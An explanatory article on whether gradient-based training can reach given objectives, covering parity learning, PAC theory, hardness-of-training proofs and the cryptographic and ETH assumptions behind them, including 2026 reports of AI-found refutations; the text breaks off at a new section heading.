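# Which training objectives can gradient methods optimise in practice?

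## What does it mean for an objective to be out of reach of training?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is an automatic search for good values of those weights. Engineers choose a training objective, which is a single quantity for the search to minimise, such as the average error on a set of examples, or to maximise if it measures success. The target is the behaviour that would score best. An objective is out of reach of a training method when some weights would score well on it, but the method does not find them with a realistic amount of data and computation. This happens even with some targets that can be written down in one line.

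### How gradient training works

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can compute when its wiring stays fixed and its weights vary.

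The two main forms of objective are a loss, which measures error, and a reward, which measures success. Training lowers the loss or raises the reward. A loss might be, for example, the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the right answers. Rewards are useful when nobody has a right answer for the model to copy but its output can still be judged. The judge can be a program that checks the result or, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, a second model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

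Almost all deep learning then relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight moves slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, computes the slopes again, and repeats:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L the loss, ∇L(w) the gradient and η a small step size. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, and the good weights may be far away.

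Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of computation because it averages over every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch, so each step is noisier but takes much less computation. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe SGD as central to large-scale machine learning, where more conventional gradient techniques tend to perform poorly. When the objective is a reward, policy gradient methods similarly estimate the gradient of the expected reward from the model's own attempts.

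### Three questions, and a target that separates them

Whether a network can learn a target involves three questions, which *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) treats separately: whether the network can express the target, whether the available examples determine it, and whether an algorithm can find the right weights in reasonable time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes a similar division into approximation, generalisation and optimisation. A large enough model and plenty of examples do not guarantee that an algorithm can find the right weights in reasonable time, though people often cite one or the other as evidence that it can.

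The standard example is parity. Each data point has n inputs, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the inputs in a fixed, hidden subset of size k. The label is therefore −1 when an odd number of those k inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. If the hidden subset contains inputs 2, 5 and 9, the label is x₂·x₅·x₉ and the other inputs don't affect it. The learner sees random data points with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones, which guessing gets right half the time.

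A small network can express any parity. The label depends only on the sum of the k hidden inputs, which takes k + 1 values. As the sum rises from −k to k in steps of two, the label alternates between −1 and +1, so a zigzag line through k + 1 points reproduces it exactly. Each ReLU neuron adds one bend to the line. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that one hidden layer of k + 1 neurons is enough, with weights of modest size.

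Relatively few examples are also needed to determine the subset, provided the labels contain no errors. Two different parities agree on a uniformly random input with probability one half, so a given wrong candidate matches all m examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so after n + 10 examples the chance that any wrong one still matches is below one in a thousand. For 30 inputs, 40 examples are enough to single out one subset from about a billion.

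And an efficient algorithm can find it. If 0 and 1 replace +1 and −1, each example becomes a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with one unknown per input: is this input in the subset or not? Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves m of these equations in n unknowns in time proportional to mn², the figure that *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives. For 40 examples and 30 inputs that comes to something like 36,000 elementary steps, a trivial amount of work for any computer. (Noisy labels wreck this method, and researchers believe that the noisy problem is hard for every algorithm.)

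Gradient training does far worse on random parities. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer ten times as wide as the number of inputs, which is several times the width needed. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of inputs grew, and at around 30 inputs the networks never did better than guessing. They failed because the gradient is almost the same whichever subset of the inputs defines the parity.

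An experiment with a fixed budget cannot rule out that longer training would succeed. Shoshani and Shamir address this for one kind of training. They prove that for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, standard random starting weights and a little random noise in every step, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k before it makes any meaningful progress. However, with noise of variance one and a network wide enough to express the parity, the theorem's constants are such that it applies only when the hidden subset has more than a thousand members, so it does not strictly cover the 30-input experiment. The theorem and the experiment both suggest that gradient descent has difficulty learning parities, but they concern problems of very different sizes.

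The problem affects transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as well as small, older networks. Researchers can build a transformer by hand that computes parity, yet transformers struggle to learn parity from examples, as *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) recounts.

Training can fail without getting stuck in a bad local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights makes things worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. Very flat regions of the loss can delay the search just as much. Bad local minima do not seem to explain why parity is hard to learn, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not trace their failures to them. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) went further and analysed a simplified relative of neural networks that can also express parity.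 They proved that, among solutions with the smallest possible weights, this model has no bad local minima, and gradient descent still cannot learn parity in any reasonable number of steps.

So rewarding a behaviour does not by itself make training find it. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for every correct parity answer. The objective is right, because a network that computes parity would get every point. But the untrained network gets half of them by chance, and gradient training can leave it at that score indefinitely.

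Whether an objective is out of reach depends on the training method. A program that ignores its data and always outputs one particular parity succeeds trivially if that parity is the target. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) construct special starting weights from which SGD, fed one example at a time, can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They design the network so that its updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm. Gradient descent that averages over very large batches, with a modest amount of noise, cannot learn parities from any starting weights. Nobody trains networks from such contrived weights, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to, but their result means that a claim that an objective is out of reach has to specify the algorithm, the starting weights and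 the form of the data. The content of the examples also matters. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) contains a proof that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity when the training examples also show the intermediate steps.

### Learning, defined precisely

Theorists usually make "an efficient algorithm can learn this" precise with a definition that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. An unknown target f belongs to a class that the learner knows in advance, such as all parities on n inputs. The learner receives independent random inputs x from an unknown distribution D, each with its label f(x), and outputs a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must satisfy

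Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

for a new x from the same D. The guarantee has to hold for every target in the class, every distribution, and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1. The error allowance ε is there because the learner may never see some rare inputs. The failure allowance δ covers an unlucky, unrepresentative sample.

An efficient learner must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem size, n. A running time of n³ qualifies, but 2ⁿ does not. When n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

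Data are seldom the bottleneck in this theory. If a learner picks its hypothesis from a finite class H, then any hypothesis that fits

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples meets the PAC requirement. For parities on 30 inputs, with 1% error and a 0.1% chance of failure, that works out at about 2,770 examples, whatever the distribution. The same formula shows that a polynomial number of examples is enough even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which is about as rich a class as anyone could want. Finding a circuit that fits them is where the trouble starts.

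Requiring success on new inputs is important because matching the training examples alone can be easy. Livni and colleagues point out that when a network's last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, an algorithm can generally leave the earlier weights at random values and solve only for the output weights. This problem is tractable, and solving it gives the lowest possible training loss, but the resulting network overfits badly. For example, it would memorise 40 parity labels and do no better than chance on a new input.

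In PAC learning, a proper learner must output a hypothesis of the same form as the target, while an improper learner may output any hypothesis that predicts well and that a computer can evaluate quickly. This difference can decide whether a problem is tractable. For example, a 3-term DNF formula is an OR of three AND-conditions, such as "(a and b) or (c and not d) or (b and e)". Finding a formula of this form that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. But every such formula can be rewritten as an AND of OR-conditions with at most three parts each, and with n inputs there are at most (2n)³ such OR-conditions. An improper learner can therefore start with all of them, remove each one that some positive example violates, and output the AND of the rest. This takes polynomial time and produces a hypothesis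 that predicts the target well, although the learner never finds the target's shorter three-term form.

Training a network larger than the task requires is improper learning in the same sense. So even if a theorem shows that finding the best weights for a fixed, small architecture is hard, a larger network may still predict well.

### Hard for whom, and how often

A problem is worst-case hard if no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it. It is average-case hard if efficient algorithms fail even on typical random instances. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) explains that average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness. The reverse does not follow. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a graph contains a path that visits every point exactly once. This problem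 is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, but an algorithm can solve it on random graphs in expected time proportional to the size of the graph.

A theorem that network training is hard in the worst case shows that the algorithm fails on some target, which may be unlike anything people want to learn. Furman and colleagues draw roughly this lesson, arguing that since networks do learn practical tasks well, practical targets must have some helpful property that worst-case targets lack. Parity is harder to dismiss in this way. Older results showed only that each algorithm of a certain kind fails on some parity, possibly a different one for each algorithm. Shoshani and Shamir's result holds for every individual parity on a large enough subset of the inputs, including the product of all the inputs, so an unlucky choice of subset does not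 explain the failure. No theorem about parity can establish whether real tasks contain anything like a large parity.

"Polynomial time" is also a rough measure of what is feasible, because it ignores constant factors and puts no limit on the exponent. Servedio's survey describes many learning algorithms whose running time grows like n^O(k), where k measures the complexity of the target. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but with n = 1,000 and an exponent of 10 it comes to 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second more than 30,000 years. Conversely, a running time of 1.001ⁿ is exponential but amounts to less than three steps at n = 1,000.

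A recent example shows how little such bounds can matter in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. The result is important for theory. But *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, a Turkish news report from Tamindir, reports that both algorithms are purely theoretical and make no practical software faster. Someone paying for a training run needs to know how many examples and steps a given target requires at a given size, and an asymptotic bound may not provide that.

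### A missed objective and a bad one

A trained model can also disappoint because its developers rewarded the wrong thing, even if the optimiser worked well. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a test setup in which a large reward model stands in for human judges and a smaller one learns to imitate it. Training then maximises the smaller model's score. Past some point, that score can keep rising while the large model's score falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

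When a network is trained to compute the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits, the objective is correct but the score never improves. Reachability concerns only this kind of failure. A better reward model may fix overoptimisation, but defining the correct parity answer more carefully won't help a network that cannot find the subset.

The value the objective reaches usually distinguishes a badly chosen objective from a failure of search. A high score with bad behaviour suggests that the objective was badly chosen. A low score is harder to interpret, because it counts as a failure of search only if better weights exist and the data are sufficient to identify them. We know that good weights exist for parity because we can write them down by hand. Nobody can do this for most real tasks, so a flat training curve may equally mean that the network is too small or that there is too little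 data.

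## Is finding good weights hard for every algorithm, and what do the proofs assume?

Gradient descent fails on large parities that Gaussian elimination solves easily, so its failure does not show that a problem is hard. Complexity theorists ask whether any efficient algorithm could take a set of examples and return good weights. If the network has a fixed size, the answer in the worst case is almost certainly no. If the learner may return any program that predicts well, the answer still seems to be no for moderately complex targets, but the proofs need stronger assumptions. Many of the more precise bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI refuted in October 2026.

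### Fitting a fixed network exactly

In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof about a small network with n inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights classifies every example in a labelled list correctly. So no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every list unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast algorithm.

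Their proof turns each instance of a known hard problem, set splitting, into a training set. In set splitting, someone has n objects and a list of groups of them, and must colour every object red or blue so that no group is all one colour. Suppose first that the output neuron computes AND, so the network outputs 1 exactly when both hidden neurons accept the input. The training set then contains:

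- the all-zero input, with label 1;
- for each object, the input with a single 1 in that object's position, with label 0;
- for each group, the input with 1s in the positions of all its members, with label 1.

If some weights fit these examples, then for each single-object input, at least one hidden neuron must reject it. We colour the object red if the first neuron rejects its input, and blue otherwise. The first neuron accepts an input x if a·x ≤ t. It accepts the all-zero input, so t ≥ 0, and it rejects the input for every red object i, so aᵢ > t. If all the members of a group were red, their weights would add up to more than t, and the neuron would reject the group's input, which has label 1. The same argument rules out an all-blue group, so the colouring is a valid split.

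Conversely, any valid split gives weights that fit. The first neuron can use weight 1 for red objects, −n for blue ones and t = 1/2, and the second neuron can do the same with the colours swapped. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve set splitting quickly. Blum and Rivest added a few more examples to force the output neuron to behave like AND.

The theorem also applies to proper PAC learning, even though a PAC learner is allowed some error. A PAC learner has to succeed on every distribution, including the uniform distribution over m given examples. If the error allowance ε is below 1/m, its hypothesis must classify all m examples correctly. So a proper learner for this network would also solve the fitting problem, with high probability. This rules out efficient proper learning if NP ≠ RP, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that also covers randomised algorithms.

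For a single ReLU neuron, the difficulty depends on whether any weights fit the labels perfectly. If some do, linear programming finds them, because each label imposes a linear constraint, w·x = y if y is positive and w·x ≤ 0 if y is zero. If none do, finding the weights with the smallest squared error is NP-hard, as Surbhi Goel, Adam Klivans, Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman proved in 2021. They also proved that fitting a weighted sum of two or more ReLUs is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

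Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich showed in 2023 that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even when each input consists of two numbers. This result requires the number of neurons to grow. With k neurons and m points in the plane, an algorithm can try every way of dividing the points with k lines and solve an easy problem for each. One line can divide the points in about m² ways, so k lines give about m²ᵏ combinations, which is polynomial in m when k is fixed. For 1,000 points and three neurons, that is already about 10¹⁸ combinations.

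### Allowing a larger network

Blum and Rivest's proof requires the learner to return exactly two hidden neurons. Livni and colleagues showed how much easier the problem can become when the learner may use more. One of their cases is a network whose hidden neurons square their weighted sums. With one hidden layer, it computes

Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ

Here M is a symmetric n × n matrix. The squared error is a convex function of the entries of M, so it has no bad local minima, and standard methods find the best M in polynomial time. Turning M back into a network takes up to n hidden neurons. A learner limited to two neurons must search only among matrices of rank two, and that problem is not convex.

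This is a move from proper to improper learning. Proper learning is NP-hard for Blum and Rivest's small network, but the difficulty of improper learning is unknown. With an AND at the output, the network computes an intersection of two half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) lists improper learning of such intersections in polynomial time, for any constant number of half-spaces, as a longstanding open problem. Alman, Patel and Servedio's *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) gives the first algorithm that learns even two of them in time 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For any function of k half-spaces, the algorithm takes time 2^(√n·(log n)^O(k)), which is still far from polynomial.

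### Hardness whatever the learner returns

The set-splitting proof works because anyone can read a colouring off the two hidden neurons. A learner that returns a large network or some other program may classify every example correctly without revealing a colouring. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, call this the biggest challenge in proving that learning is hard, because the standard reductions from NP-hard problems do not seem to apply.

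Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) proved that if NP problems were easy on average, an efficient learner would exist for all polynomial-size circuits, on any input distribution that an efficient program can sample. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out the proof, which covers even agnostic learning, where no function in the class has to fit the labels exactly. So a proof that improper learning is hard on such distributions would also prove that NP problems are hard on average, which nobody knows how to derive from P ≠ NP. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar, 2026) proves NP-hardness of learning, but assumes a very strong form of program obfuscation and limits on the power of proof systems.

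Cryptography provides average-case hardness directly. Its basic object is the one-way function, which Jayant (2024) defines in *Computational Hardness of Learning* as a function that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on random inputs with more than a negligible chance of success. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions, one for each secret key, that are easy to compute with the key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell a random member of the family from a function whose every output is a coin flip.

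An efficient learner for a class that contains a pseudorandom function family would break that family, because someone could use the learner to tell whether a box computes a function from the family or a truly random one.

1. They choose m random inputs, record the box's outputs, and give these labelled examples to the learner, which returns a hypothesis h.
2. They choose a new random input x and compare h(x) with the box's output.
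3. If the two match, they guess that the function is pseudorandom.

With ε and δ both set to 0.05, h matches a pseudorandom function at least 90% of the time. For a truly random function, the output at a new input is independent of the learner's data, so h matches it half the time. This gap contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. The argument doesn't depend on the form of h, so it applies to improper learners too. Since a polynomial-size network can imitate the logic gates of any polynomial-time program, no efficient algorithm learns all polynomial-size networks if one-way functions exist.

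In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this argument to much simpler targets by using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore generate unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random bits, with the encrypted text as the input and the original bit as the label. The target is the decryption function, so a learner that predicts it on new inputs can read other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant used this to prove that learning Boolean formulas, finite automata or threshold networks with a constant number of layers would break systems such as RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Their result holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing.

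*On Learning vs. Refutation* relates PAC learning a class to refutation, which roughly means recognising when labels are random rather than produced by a function in the class. If no efficient algorithm can do this, the class is hard to learn. Conversely, an efficient refutation algorithm can be turned into a learner.

### Shallow networks on Gaussian inputs

In Kearns and Valiant's construction the inputs are encrypted messages, which look nothing like ordinary data. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi showed in 2021 that, if a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists, shallow ReLU networks can be hard to learn even when the inputs are well behaved, such as independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

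A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. Daniely and Vardi assume that such a generator can be local, meaning that each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, through a fixed rule. In their learning problem, each input is a list of k seed positions, the label is the corresponding output bit, and the seed defines the hidden target function. A small network can compute this function, because it only has to pick out k bits and apply the rule. But an efficient learner that could predict new labels could also tell the generator's output from a random string, which the assumption rules out.

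The last step moves hard targets from ±1 inputs to Gaussian ones. The signs of Gaussian inputs are random ±1 values, so a network can take the signs first and then apply a target that is hard on random ±1 inputs. But a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from −1 to +1 at zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore add neurons that push the output to zero whenever some input is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. Attaching random magnitudes to the entries of a labelled ±1 example produces a correctly labelled Gaussian one, so a learner for the Gaussian problem would also solve the original problem.

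In 2022, Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved that ReLU networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs, even when the labels contain no noise. The proof assumes that a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding is hard. In that problem, each random input a is labelled by computing a·s for a hidden list of whole numbers s, taking the remainder after division by a fixed number q, and rounding it to a coarser scale. They also proved a statistical query bound, which needs no such assumption because it covers only algorithms that see averages over the data. These results show that Gaussian inputs alone do not make learning easy, but the hard networks in the proofs have specially built weights, so a typical shallow network may still be easy to learn.

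The choice of assumption also affects how simple the hard targets can be. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* studies a learner that sees only the final answer of a model that repeatedly applies a simple linear rule to its own output. Under an assumption about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), no efficient learner beats guessing once the number of steps grows slightly faster than log d · log log d, where d is the input size. If random K-SAT formulas (random logic puzzles) are hard to refute, slightly more than log d steps are enough to make learning this hard.

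### What each group of results rests on

| Assumption | Learning results that need it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP, or NP ≠ RP for randomised learners | Exact fitting and proper learning of small fixed networks | Unproved, widely believed |
| ETH, randomised ETH, Gap-ETH | More precise time bounds, mostly for proper learning | False |
| Random K-SAT is hard to refute | Improper learning of some logic formulas | Open; related assumptions failed in 2015 |
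| Local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and Vardi's shallow networks | Open |
| Noisy parity is hard | Noisy parities and any class that contains them | Open; attacks improved in 2026 |
| Learning with errors or rounding is hard | Two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs | Open; a quantum attack exists on structured variants |
| Factoring or RSA is hard | Kearns and Valiant's formulas, automata and threshold networks | No efficient attack on ordinary computers is public |

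P ≠ NP is the safest of these assumptions. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns polynomials that take many additions and multiplications to compute. The proofs do not settle P versus NP, though their methods may help (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

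NP-hardness excludes polynomial time but allows running times such as n^(log n). For more precise bounds, theorists relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. ETH is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn). Randomised ETH extends this to algorithms that make random choices. Gap-ETH is the assumption that even distinguishing satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from ones that are far from satisfiable takes exponential time.

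OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms run in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for every c, and ETH is false. Randomised ETH and Gap-ETH make stronger claims than ETH, so they are false too.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods using a puzzle made of on/off switches and rules. The task is to count the settings that obey every rule. This would be much faster if the switches fell into separate groups with no rule linking them, since one could count each group's settings and multiply. Hard puzzles do not split like this, so the method adds a variable, T, that gradually changes which switches the rules depend on. The puzzle is the original one at T = 0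 and nearly splits into groups at some other values of T. Because the total is a polynomial in T, the algorithm can compute it at those other values and then work back to T = 0.

Three switches have eight settings, and five of them obey both the rules "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Replacing switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3 changes the total from 5 to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the two rules share no switches and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. That value and the slope, −2, are enough to recover the original count of 5.

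The result is secure. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI had the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes ETH. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a separate 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Some experts had expected this outcome, including Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent ETH sceptic, who said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated.

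The algorithms are far from practical use. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with a bounded number of conditions per variable, the guarantee in OpenAI's sharper proof beats trying every setting only when the size of the formula is a number with more than a billion binary digits. The result still undermines theorems in learning theory of the form "if ETH holds, this learning problem takes at least so long", because their premise is now false. Their conclusions may well be true, but the theorems no longer support them.

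Several learning bounds are in this position:

- Goel and colleagues used Gap-ETH, among other assumptions, to prove lower bounds on the time that proper learners need to fit ReLUs to a given accuracy. Their NP-hardness results do not depend on it.
- *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) used randomised ETH to show that learning monotone formulas, which contain AND and OR but no NOT, takes more than polynomial time even if the learner may return a polynomially larger monotone circuit.
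- *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) contains two versions of a result about classes that a slow learner can learn from few examples. The version that assumes NP ≠ RP excludes polynomial-time learners that use O(log n) examples, and it stands. The version that assumes randomised ETH excludes even slightly exponential learners with a small multiple of n examples, and it needs a new basis.

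### What can replace it

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older, weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. SH is the assumption that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm decides whether a logic formula of length L is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c < 1.

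A simple rule converts many old proofs. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s (variables plus conditions) into an instance of another problem of size about s^b, then under SH no algorithm solves that problem in time 2^O(N^(1/b−ε)), where N is the size of its instances. With b = 2, ETH excluded algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √N, and SH excludes exponents up to N^0.49. Brunner and colleagues prove the same rule for randomised algorithms, which matters because learners are usually randomised. They also show that SH implies a gap version of 3-SAT hardness, a natural starting point for repairing results that used Gap-ETH.

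The conversion is not automatic, though. SH cannot be used to prove logarithmic factors in an exponent. For one graph problem with a k × k grid of points, ETH rules out every algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k log k, while an algorithm with an exponent proportional to k would be consistent with SH. A learning bound that depends on such a factor would be weaker under SH. Brunner and colleagues' examples come from logic, graphs and geometry, with none from learning, so each learning bound still needs its own proof under SH.

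Xiaoyu Li discussed the consequences for learning theory in a note posted on 29 October 2026. As Brunner and colleagues describe it, Li proposes a family of assumptions, one for each constant c, that no randomised algorithm decides formulas of length L in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms already refute the versions with c below 1/2, and the others remain open. These assumptions preserve some of the logarithmic detail that SH loses, but they are riskier, since a modest improvement to the algorithms could refute more of them.

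Another candidate is FPT ≠ W[1], which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses as a basis for lower bounds. It implies, for example, that no algorithm finds k mutually connected points in a graph of n points in time f(k)·n^c, with the same exponent c for every k. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) lists it with ETH among the assumptions relevant to proper learning of decision trees. If FPT = W[1], satisfiability has a subexponential algorithm, but such an algorithm does not imply FPT = W[1], so the new algorithms leave this assumption open.

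*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts that researchers announced refutations of ETH, its stronger form SETH, and a separate conjecture about sums of three integers within the same few weeks. Theorists had used all three for years because nobody could find faster algorithms, but that failure turned out to be weaker evidence than it looked.

### How safe are the average-case assumptions?

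An assumption in learning theory had already failed in this way. Daniely and colleagues' 2014 results assumed that, for certain families of random constraint problems, no efficient algorithm can certify that a random instance has no solution. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) showed that this was false even in the three special cases they had used. Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz later re-derived one of the main results, on the hardness of learning DNF formulas (ORs of AND-conditions), from the assumption that random K-SAT is hard to refute. But according to *On Learning vs. Refutation*, the new bound excludes at best quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n), while the best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly n^(1/3).

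Noisy parity is the parity problem from the introduction with a fraction η of the labels flipped. Gaussian elimination fails on it because adding equations also adds their errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sum of 30 equations is right about 50.06% of the time, barely better than chance. When the hidden subset can be any size, the best known algorithms for a constant noise rate take time around 2^(n/log n).

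A closely related problem, noisy k-XOR, is easier to attack. Each example gives the noisy parity of k randomly chosen bits of a long hidden string. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) surveys the known attacks, all of which look for a small set of examples in which every chosen position appears an even number of times. XORing the labels of these examples cancels the hidden bits and leaves only the combined noise. If the set is small enough, the result is nearly always 0, whereas for random labels it is 0 half the time.

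Bangachev also improves on the best previous method for part of the range. The new algorithm sets aside a small block of positions and keeps the examples that have exactly two positions outside it. Each of these examples can be treated as an edge joining those two positions in a graph, and loops in a graph are easy to find. Adding up the examples around a loop cancels everything outside the block, and Gaussian elimination handles the positions inside it. With n = 1,000, k = 5 and a noise rate of about 0.4%, this lowers the number of examples needed from roughly 250,000 to roughly 63,000, ignoring constant factors.

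These attacks also undermine the low-degree method, a popular way of predicting which problems are hard. The method predicts that a problem is hard if no low-degree polynomial in the data can distinguish structured data from pure noise. For noisy k-XOR with k = 5 and n = 1,000, it predicts hardness at every noise level when there are fewer than about 32 million examples. Bangachev attributes the wrong prediction to Gaussian elimination, which low-degree polynomials cannot imitate.

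A formal conjecture behind the method requires noise and a high degree of symmetry to exclude such exceptions, but its quasi-polynomial version is false. The counterexample hides an error-correcting code in data that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from random data, and a decoding algorithm finds the code in quasi-polynomial time despite the noise. So a low-degree bound is evidence of hardness only when the problem has no hidden algebraic structure that another method could use, and parity has this kind of structure.

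Learning with errors resembles noisy parity with larger numbers. The task is to find a hidden list of numbers s from labelled examples. Each example is a random list a, and its label is the remainder when a·s plus a small random error is divided by q. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard partly because solving random instances would also solve the worst cases of some lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between two lattice points.

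On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. The main result is a quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, variants of the learning with errors (LWE) problem with extra algebraic structure. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time when the parameters grow in a certain way, but is far slower than older attacks at the sizes in use. Anthropic says in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise it in unstructured ones.

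People who protect data care most about how much computation an attack takes at real key sizes. Hardness-of-learning theorems describe how the required computation grows with n, so a purely asymptotic attack can be decisive for them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the outside cryptographers who assessed the main result also saw its significance as asymptotic. Plain learning with errors lacks the extra structure that the algorithm needs, so the attack does not undermine proofs based on it. Proofs that assume Ring-LWE or Module-LWE is hard for quantum computers need to be re-examined.

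On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect any assumption behind a hardness-of-learning theorem.

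## Why does the gradient say almost nothing about some targets?

Gradient descent fails on parity because the gradient, averaged over all possible inputs, barely depends on the hidden subset. A short calculation shows how weak this dependence is, without any unproved assumption.

### The size of the signal

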